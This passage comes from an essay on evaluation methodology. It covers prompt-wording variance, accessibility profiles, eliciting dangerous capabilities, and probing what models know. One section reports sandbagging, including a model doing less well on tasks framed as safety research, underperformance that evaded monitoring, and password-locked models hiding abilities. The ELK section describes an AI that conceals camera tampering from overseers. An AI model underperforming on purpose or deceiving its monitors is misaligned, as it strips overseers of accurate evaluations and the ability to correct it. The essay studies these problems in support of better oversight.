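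The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3, and two older open models, Vicuna and BLOOM. The researchers took the questions from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and three other sets, and checked them by hand. Almost none of the techniques made a statistically significant difference.

Their earlier version, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), gives figures for five of the findings on six models. The researchers used 150 questions from each set because they preferred a few sound questions to more questions with errors. Punctuation problems alone affected 10.9% of CommonsenseQA questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed average accuracy by 0%, and the emotional lines and expert roles each raised it by 1%. Accuracy fell by 1% whether the user claimed to be highly educated or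 to have little education. Re-Reading raised accuracy significantly only on the two Llama 3 models.

The original EmotionPrompting paper claimed a relative improvement of 115%, but it tested 11 emotional lines and emphasised the best. Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the published results over all 11 lines and found a relative improvement of 2.58% across all benchmarks.

The replication is strong evidence against large average effects on these models. Six models answered 750 questions each, giving 4,500 answers per prompt. If those answers were independent, they would rule out an average gain of more than about 2 points from the step-by-step request. But the baseline prompt already allowed reasoning. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the request and 931 with it, so the result shows that adding the request had little effect on average accuracy, but not how much the reasoning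 itself helped.

The evidence is much weaker for a single model on one question set. With 150 questions and d = 0.20, even a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 10 points or more, and the researchers' tests appear to have been unpaired. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3-70B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 8.67 points, or 13 questions, which was not significant in their test. If 22 answers had changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, the same gain would have been significant under McNemar's test, which is paired.

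Some of their significant results could also be due to chance. On StrategyQA, the same model lost 11.33 points with the step-by-step prompt, a drop that was significant at the 5% level. But that prompt was tested on 30 combinations of model and question set, and we would expect one or two to pass that threshold by chance. The Re-Reading gains on Llama 3 are large enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Leviathan and colleagues later also found that repeating a prompt helps.

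### Wordings as a sample

When a test compares one direct prompt with one fact-list prompt, the measured accuracy gap depends partly on how each prompt is worded. If accuracy varies across equally sensible wordings of each prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, the choice of wordings adds a standard error of 2.8 points to the gap, however many questions the test includes. Averaging over ten wordings of each prompt reduces this error to 0.9 points.

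Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *State of What Art?*, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million responses. They had GPT-3.5 reword each task's instructions, removed faulty versions by hand and kept around 200 per task. In the main experiment, the wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 model by 46%. On one task, the model that ranked first with one wording ranked ninth with another.

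Most of these models were small and date from 2023 or earlier. Many tasks also required replies to match the expected text exactly, so some of the variation may come from rigid scoring, as Hua and colleagues argue. The basic recommendation holds whatever the size of the effect. Mizrahi and colleagues propose reporting results over many wordings and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. A company that will use one carefully chosen prompt may want the best score, while a developer who wants a model to work for everyone may care more about the average.

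Testing every wording on every question is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by testing each wording on only a few questions and estimating the rest. In its simplest form, their method gives wording i an ease θᵢ and question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

An easy wording raises the chance of a right answer, and a hard question lowers it. The researchers estimate these effects from the answers they have, then use them to estimate each wording's overall score. On MMLU, they estimated how scores varied over 100 wordings with about as much testing as two wordings would need in full. They suggest using the median to measure typical performance and the 95th percentile to gauge what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

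The formula assumes that a better wording is better for every question. This is often false. Meincke and colleagues found that replacing a request with an order greatly improved performance on some questions and greatly reduced it on others. The method can still estimate the spread of overall scores well, but it is poorly suited to finding which questions a fact list helps.

### Accessibility profiles

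In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues proposed a way to report results for individual questions. They keep the instructions fixed and reword the question. A question's *accessibility* is the share of equivalent wordings that the model answers correctly, and a model's *accessibility profile* is the spread of these shares over a benchmark.

They call a question *reliable* if the model is right under every wording tested, *brittle* if it is right under some and *absent* if it is right under none. The *latent* share of a benchmark includes both the reliable and the brittle questions. Two further measures describe what happens over k randomly chosen wordings. If A is a question's accessibility, then

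Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k are right. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, while another has a 50% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Both average 50% accuracy, but the first scores 50% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

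The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write the new wordings and removed those too similar to the original. Two other models then checked that the meaning was the same, and people agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. The final sets had 106 to 902 questions from each of six benchmarks, with at least five wordings per question.

For the median model, 37% of MMLU questions and 55% of TruthfulQA questions were brittle. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders 53% of the time. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

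To check whether random sampling alone could explain these differences, the researchers compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. Answers disagreed more between wordings than between repeats in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's marks differed 6.6% of the time between repeats of one wording and 17.2% of the time between wordings.

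The labels depend on how many wordings the tester tries. Adding a wording can turn a reliable or absent question into a brittle one, but not the reverse. Guessing inflates the latent share on multiple-choice tests, just as it inflates pass@k. It affects the reliable share much less, because five random guesses among four options are all correct only 0.1% of the time. The reliable share is therefore the safer measure on MMLU.

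A profile need not require more resources than an ordinary test. With two wordings for half of the questions, the researchers could estimate average accessibility about as precisely as ordinary accuracy on five of the six benchmarks.

Profiles can also show changes that average accuracy misses. Turning on built-in reasoning in six Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by only 3.0 points on average, but 25% of questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The reliable share fell by 10.9 points. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while the reliable share fell by 4.4 points.

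The same comparison would be useful for fact lists, which Faghih and colleagues did not test. A list might produce some right answers on questions where the model had none before, or it might make the model reliable on brittle questions. Both changes could raise accuracy by the same 2 points, and only the profile would distinguish them.

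## What the gaps mean for capability evaluations

A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do a particular task. Companies and governments use these evaluations, some of which are multiple-choice, partly to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards before release. A gap of a few points between two prompts is a nuisance to most leaderboard readers, but it matters more when a decision depends on a model being below some level of ability. With a poor prompt, a model may score lower than it could.

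The concern rests on three premises:

1. A success rate above chance means that some procedure can reach the ability.
2. A failure means only that this procedure did not reach it.
3. A decision about a dangerous capability needs an upper estimate of what the model can do.

If all three hold, weak prompting can give false reassurance. They mostly do hold, though none of them is quite right as it stands.

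### Successes with other causes

A model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Balepur and colleagues found that strong models often score well above chance when they see only the options. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that a model can reach the right option by ruling out the others. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option virology test and 45% when it sees only the options. The full-test score is 35 points above chance, but seeing the questions accounts for only 15 of those points, and the other 20 may not reflect any knowledge of virology.

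The best of many prompts can also score well by luck. If a program that guesses at random answers 198 four-option questions under each of 20 prompts, its best score will average about 31%, nearly two standard errors above the 25% expected by chance.

A success with neither of these causes is good evidence of knowledge, but knowledge is only part of the risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately. It argues that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them.

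### How much a failure tells us

A model may fail a test because of the way the tester asked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. It concludes that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how they were elicited is really a claim about a test configuration.

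Still, the word "only" in the second premise is too strong. A failure is some evidence that the ability is missing, and its weight depends on how likely the procedure was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and r the chance that the procedure would reveal it. If a model without the ability always fails, then

P(ability | failure) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)]

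With π at 50% and r at 60%, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 29%. Three failures under independent procedures lower it to 6%. But the procedures may all miss the ability for the same reason, such as the model refusing the topic however the question is worded. In that case, the two extra failures leave the probability at 29%. Failures on twenty rewordings of one prompt are therefore weaker evidence that the ability is absent than failures on a few different procedures, such as a direct prompt, built-in reasoning and a version of the model trained not to refuse.

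r is the weak point, because nobody can measure it directly for an ability that no procedure has revealed. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. They also argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

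### How high the estimate has to be

Many evaluations do not need an upper estimate. For example, a firm choosing a model to answer customers' questions wants to know how it handles ordinary prompts. *Best Practice* (2026) suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

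For a dangerous capability, the estimate should cover what a determined malicious user could get out of the model, which may be well below the most that anyone could get. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that such users differ in elicitation skill and access to computing power. They also differ in how well they know the subject, which affects how well they can write prompts and judge the answers. These differences can shrink over time, though, since a novice can copy a prompt or scaffold that an expert has published.

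Companies do not always explain how their tests compare with what real attackers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies on this point, among others. One policy, which scored 50%, lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but gives no evidence that these would match a real attacker's efforts.

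### The UK protocol

The AI Security Institute wrote its protocol to help different teams run elicitation experiments in the same way. It is a checklist of good practice, covering experimental design, the craft of prompting and the sharing of results. For a multiple-choice test, a tester following it would do roughly this:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a direct prompt, and decide how to analyse the results.
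2. Run a small pilot study.
3. Find and fix gross failures, such as a tool that does not work or a model that misreads the instructions.
4. Try a range of techniques. These include prompts that ask for a chain of thought, tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another.
5. Check that no test questions have leaked into the material used for tuning, and allow for differences between the tuning and test questions.
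6. Report failed attempts as well as successful ones in a standard format, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

Some of these techniques change what a test measures. If the model has internet access, a knowledge test also measures how well it searches. That is a problem for someone studying what a model has stored, but it is fair in a risk assessment, since a malicious user can search too.

The International Network's guidance refers readers to the UK protocol and suggests using 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. It calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

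On a small benchmark, this division leaves few questions for the final run. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions. If the model answers 20% of them correctly under only one of two prompts, a paired test would need a gap of about 18 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 9 points for the full set. The guidance says, though, that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more. A tester could also tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep all 198 for the final run.

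### Elicitation gains as training compute

The Institute compares the gains from elicitation to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues (2023) popularised this comparison in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. A technique's *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without it. For example, the gain is 5 if a model that writes a fact list scores as well as a directly prompted model trained with five times the compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20.

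The unit is useful because it shows how far a cheap change at test time could bring a model towards the level of a more expensive one. But each value applies only to a particular benchmark and group of models, and the estimates predate reasoning models. Current models already have built in part of the gain that a step-by-step prompt gave in 2023, so routinely adding a factor of five to their scores would be a mistake.

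The AI Security Institute also considers elicitation useful for forecasting, because later models may be able to do with a plain prompt what today's models can do with an elaborate scaffold.

### Estimating a ceiling by optimising prompts

In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tried to estimate the highest score each model could reach through changes to the prompt alone. They started from HELM, a set of public leaderboards that give every model the same prompt on a given benchmark. They then used DSPy, a program that breaks a prompt into an instruction and solved examples and can search for better versions of both.

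They ran two kinds of search. In the first, the model answered training questions, and its successful replies became candidate examples. The program tried random sets of up to three of these and kept the set that scored best on separate validation questions. In the second, a language model also proposed new instructions, and the program searched for the best combination of instruction and examples. In one of the resulting instructions, the model is a medical expert in a busy emergency room, and the patient's life may depend on its accuracy.

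The table gives average accuracy in per cent over seven benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and several medical tests.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 64.81 | 61.41 | 61.04 | 70.93 |
| DSPy layout, no request for reasoning | 65.10 | 61.69 | 59.69 | 73.24 |
| DSPy layout, step by step | 69.36 | 66.21 | 65.67 | 72.73 |
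| Optimised examples | 69.34 | 66.19 | 65.87 | 73.07 |
| Optimised instruction and examples | 69.80 | 66.19 | 65.34 | 73.07 |

The last three prompts beat the standard one by about 4 points on average. The gain was close to 5 points for the three ordinary models and 2 for o3-mini, which reasons by default. Nearly all of it came from asking for reasoning. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 64.9% with the new layout, 68.5% once the prompt asked for reasoning and 68.6% after optimisation. A tester could have got most of the gain by adding a request for reasoning, without optimising the prompt.

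Aali and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for this. Let m be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. A new prompt that moves less than m/2 of the probability cannot change which answer is most likely. The prompt would have to move 25% of the probability if m is 0.50, but only 1% if m is 0.02. They argue that reasoning makes m larger, and that a new prompt cannot change a model's answers more than it changes the reasoning before them. The second claim holds only if the prompt affects the answer entirely through the reasoning. A prompt that also changes how the model turns its reasoning into an answer could have a larger effect.

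Aali and colleagues call each model's best score its "ceiling". Some of that score is luck, because they took the best result out of five prompts on the test questions, although the searches never used those questions. The models might well have scored higher with more room to reason. Aali and colleagues kept replies below 200 tokens, about a tenth of what Claude Opus 4.5 used per GPQA Diamond question in Vals AI's tests with built-in reasoning off.

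The rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 2.2 points at their ceilings, a reversal well within the margins of error. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 ahead, a lead too large to attribute to chance. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3-mini went from 13.0 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 behind. Although the final difference is noise, the loss of the 13-point lead is too large to be chance, and it matters far more than the final order to someone choosing between the two models.

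### One prompt for all, or equal effort for each

A single fixed prompt takes little effort to use, is easy to repeat, and stops testers from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. It is also closer to ordinary use, since most people do not tune their prompts. HELM uses simple, generic prompts to encourage the development of models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

Two models given the same prompt may end up doing different tasks. HELM's standard prompt did not ask for reasoning, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered directly, while o3-mini reasoned first because OpenAI had trained it to. With a step-by-step prompt, Claude's score on MedCalc-Bench rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, while o3-mini's barely changed. Most of o3-mini's original lead therefore came from reasoning more, rather than from being better at medical calculations.

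Under the International Network's guidance, testers should always mark every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompt depends on what they want to learn. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they will learn little from a prompt that suits it badly.

Equal effort is hard to measure. Testers could count prompts tried, compute used or hours worked, and each measure might favour different models. An automatic search helps by giving each model the same number of trials on the same tuning questions, though the search method may suit some models better than others. For a leaderboard, equal effort is probably worth the extra work where models differ in how much they reason by default, with the fixed-prompt score printed beside the equal-effort score.

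Deciding whether a model is dangerous does not require equal testing effort across models, because whether a model can reach a certain level of ability does not depend on how much effort went into testing other models. If a model is close to the danger threshold, the tester should keep trying to elicit the ability, even if that model gets far more attention than the rest.

### Biology and chemistry tests in 2026

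The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how one developer handles these problems. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

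Refusals can make a model appear unable to do tasks it can do. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores from an earlier *helpful-only* version of the model, with the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests removed. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The people who tested the model by hand generally also had access to extended thinking, web search and research tools.

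One of the automated tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Anthropic had recently updated its version to support settings for thinking and effort.

| Model | Older version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 changed places, which would matter for ranking them but made no difference to the safety decision. Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches the human experts' average of 0.221, and every score in the table is more than twice that. A gap of 3 or 4 points can change a decision only when the score is near the threshold.

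The card does not report a numerical margin on this test for stronger elicitation later. Anthropic instead allows for doubt by treating the model as if it crosses the lower threshold and applying the matching safeguards, because it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model does. Better prompting could then raise the score without changing the decision.

An upper estimate matters more for the higher threshold, which Anthropic concluded the model does not cross. It based this conclusion on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch, rather than on a low test score. Red-team participants found that the model kept converging on the same design however they prompted it, which suggests that rewording alone would not remove that weakness. But some of Anthropic's science fellows said they had to rely on their expertise to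 frame questions that drew out useful information. So the model's contribution depends partly on who is asking, and a different panel might have got more from it. Anthropic again added a precaution by applying the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology that it had chosen for Mythos 5.

Safety policies have also described margins in words. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company adopted a substantially different version of the policy in February 2026, whereas the original version committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before the next capability level.

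A numerical margin would be easy to write down. A tester could take the upper end of the confidence interval and add an allowance g for better elicitation:

upper estimate = A + 1.645 × SE + g

Suppose a model scores 52% on 400 questions and the threshold is 60%. The standard error is 2.5 points, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 56%. Adding a 5-point allowance for the elicitation gap raises this to about 61%, so the tester cannot rule out that the model reaches the threshold.

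Choosing g is much harder. Aali and colleagues found an average gain of 4 points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14 on MedCalc-Bench, where an allowance equal to the average would have been far too small. Using the same allowance for every test would therefore be hard to defend. It would be better to base the allowance on how much the same model gained from earlier elicitation attempts on similar questions, though it could still be too small if an untried technique works better.

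### When a model holds back

All of this assumes that the model is trying, but a model may do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. A tester who used only the safety framing would have missed more than a third of what the model could do on these tasks.

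Monitoring may not catch this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of the same model says that it could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why harder prompting cannot settle whether a model lacks an ability. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one without the ability. Behavioural tests therefore set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and a developer who argues from them alone that a model is safe has to assume that it cooperated. Using an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can help.

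Prompting sometimes reveals a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password was enough to reveal the ability. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked against the models trained to hide it most robustly. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it, which outside testers of commercial models often do not.

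## What the gaps mean for finding out what a model knows

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question wrong with a direct prompt and right after writing a list of facts. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer all along, but that could mean four different things:

- *Encoding*: the model's weights hold the fact.
- *Recall*: the model can produce the fact when asked.
- *Recognition*: the model can pick the fact out among options.
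- *Honest report*: the model's answer matches what it internally represents as true.

A model may encode a fact that it can't recall, or recognise an answer that it would never produce. It may also repeat something people often write without representing it as true. Each kind of test therefore provides evidence about a different claim.

| Test | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
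| Multiple choice | Recognition | Whether the model guessed, and whether it could have produced the answer |
| Multiple choice after a fact list | Recognition with the list in view, and recall of any true facts in the list | Whether the facts led to the answer |
| Open questions in several wordings | Recall | Whether the model inferred the answer from other facts |
| Completing a passage that the model probably saw in training | Encoding | Whether the model can recall the fact without the passage |
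| A classifier that reads the model's internal states | Information about the answer exists inside the model | Whether the model uses that information, and whether it tracks truth or something that usually goes with it |

None of these tests establishes honest report by itself.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures encoding, recall and recognition separately. The researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia: two for encoding, four for recall and four for recognition. They asked 13 models these questions, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to each question.

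One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether the model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. They turned thinking off for both so the model could not work out the name. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the answers to either version were right.

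The model answered the recall questions without seeing the passage. Two wordings of a direct question asked for the bassist, and two of a reverse question asked for the band. The model had to get more than half of its answers right on all four wordings.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34%, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Smaller models more often had not encoded a fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

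Recall has a stricter standard than encoding, which would create a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would pass at least one of the two encoding questions for 99% of facts and all four recall questions for 66%. This example exaggerates the effect, because a model's results on questions about the same fact are related. A gap also remains under a looser standard that leaves out the reverse questions. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17.1% of the facts it had encoded.

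The passage could also help a model guess the answer. The researchers chose answers they considered hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma failed on most of the facts, which suggests that the passages contained few useful clues. A stronger model might still guess better from the same clues, so 95% to 98% may be slightly too high.

The difference between storage and access is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

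Thinking helped mainly with facts that the models had encoded. By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly. For facts they had not encoded, the researchers' summary gives a figure of 5% to 15%, though the main text puts the upper end at 20%. The researchers conclude that thinking mostly helps a model reach an encoded fact rather than derive it from others. The comparison does not prove this, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

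Reasoning made right answers more consistent in models trained to reason. Three Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to be right at least once in eight answers but less likely to be right nearly every time. A fact list also depends on a prompt, so it may have a similar effect on models without built-in reasoning.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others, as they did when Meincke and colleagues replaced a request with an order. On average, though, restoring the original passage mattered much more than changing the wording. A fact list may work in part by recreating some of that context. If a model writes such a list and then correctly answers an open question whose answer is hard to guess or infer, that is good evidence that it had encoded the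 fact. Choosing the correct answer from four options after writing a list is much weaker evidence.

### Reverse questions and the help that options give

Models often learn that A is B but fail to answer when asked what B is, a failure known as the *reversal curse*. In these tests too, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions but 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models recalled more on direct questions.

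With answer options, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues that a model with no link from B back to A should struggle with or without options. On this view, the model has the link but can't use it to produce the name.

Options also let a model answer a reverse question using only the direction it was trained on. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so an article that introduces Love and Money before Paterson trains it to go from the band to the bassist. An open reverse question requires it to go from Paterson to the band. When the band's name is among the options, the model can instead start from each band and check whether Paterson fits. Success would then show that the model recognises the answer, but not that it can get from Paterson to the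 band without options.

Some of the wrong options may also have been easy to reject. In the reverse question about Paterson, one wrong option is Friends Again, although the question already names that band as the earlier group. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

Random guessing is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers reordered the options so that the right answer appeared twice in each of the four positions. A model that picked at random would get at least five of eight right only about 3% of the time. A model that always found the same option most plausible could still pass without knowing the fact.

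These results may explain why fact lists often produce small gaps on multiple-choice tests, although the researchers did not test fact lists. If a model fails because it doesn't recall the right name, the options supply it before the model writes anything. Suppose a model can produce the answer to 70% of questions and recognise it for 90%. A fact list might raise recall to 80% but recognition only to 91%. A tester who used only multiple choice would see a gain of 1 point and might wrongly conclude that the list did little for recall.

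A fact list should help more on multiple-choice questions when the options don't state the fact needed to answer. In the question about which animal hatches from an egg, the options include "platypus" but don't mention that platypuses lay eggs. Testers could check this explanation by asking the same questions with and without options, and with and without a list.

### Knowledge that shows only inside the model

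The tests so far rely on what a model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which came a year before *Thinking to Recall*, compared a model's outputs with its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text.

They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collected many possible answers, scored every one, and paired each right answer with each wrong one:

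K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

K depends on how answers are scored. *External* methods use only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. Their *internal* method was a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained on the model's hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. They define a model as having *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

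Researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma wrote "Volvo", which counted as right, but never "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added that answer. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranked all eight correctly, compared with five for the probability of "True" and three for the probability of writing each answer.

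The probe gave the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its lead over the best external method averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

On 9% of the questions, the model did not produce a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one. Some of these cases may be luck. If the model produced only five different wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of putting the right answer first, but with hundreds of wrong answers it would rarely do so.

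This limits how much a tester can gain by sampling many answers. Taking the most likely token each time gave an average accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the samples whenever the model had not generated it, but a tester without the answer key could not do that.

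The comparison favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions of the same four kinds, while the external methods had no training. Part of the 40% may therefore come from learning the task rather than from access to the hidden states.

The definition also compares the probe with every possible external method, but the researchers could try only three. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that a better prompt or context might bring out some of this hidden knowledge. Having the model write a fact list before it judges each answer would be another external method. If that closed the gap, the knowledge would count as hard to reach, not hidden, under the definition.

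### The diamond in the vault

A model could recall a fact and still not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could train a model to report what it represents as true when they can't check the answer.

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. The footage may show a diamond because the diamond is safe or because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though people watching would see nothing wrong.

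Training the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using cases simple enough for people to be sure, may not solve this problem, because two ways of answering would do equally well. A *direct translator* puts what the AI represents into words. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, and differ when the thief has fooled them. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

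Suppose the AI has to list relevant facts before it answers. A direct translator might write that someone has put a screen in front of the camera. A human simulator would write that the diamond is visible and that no alarm has sounded, then answer that the diamond is safe. The simulator's list is detailed and supports its answer, but it adds little evidence that the answer is honest, because the same process produced both. The list shows what the AI will write, which may be what a person would expect to read.

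A gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the model is reporting more of what it knows, either. A benchmark's answer key records what people believe, so a direct translator and a human simulator could both score 100%. If a fact list raises the score, the model may be reporting more of what it represents, or it may have become better at predicting the accepted answer.

The best reply is that people can check a fact list. They can compare statements about the pedestal's weight or the times the door opened with other records. If a false story had an even chance of passing each of five independent checks, it would pass all five only about 3% of the time. On a science question, a reader can look up each fact. If the facts are true and the answer follows from them, the reader has a good argument for the answer, whatever the model internally represents.

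This reply works well for most benchmark questions, because people already know the answers and can look up the facts. It works less well in the vault example, where a list can contain only true statements and still leave out the screen in front of the camera. The AI may also control the scales and the door records, in which case they are not independent checks.

Christiano and colleagues considered a related safeguard that penalises a model for giving inconsistent answers across many situations. They suspect that a dishonest reporter could learn to pass any consistency check people can apply, though they say their argument is far from conclusive.

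The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions to the problem and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups about 90% of them into families and gives a counterexample to each family. One family would reward a model for answering differently when a diamond is safe and when its theft is well hidden, but a model could earn that reward by varying its answers at random. The counterexamples only have to be possible, so they do not show that the proposals would fail on current models.

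### Reading truth from the model's internal states

A model's words may not match what it represents, so researchers can try to examine its hidden states instead. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for representations of truth in the hidden states without using labeled answers in training.

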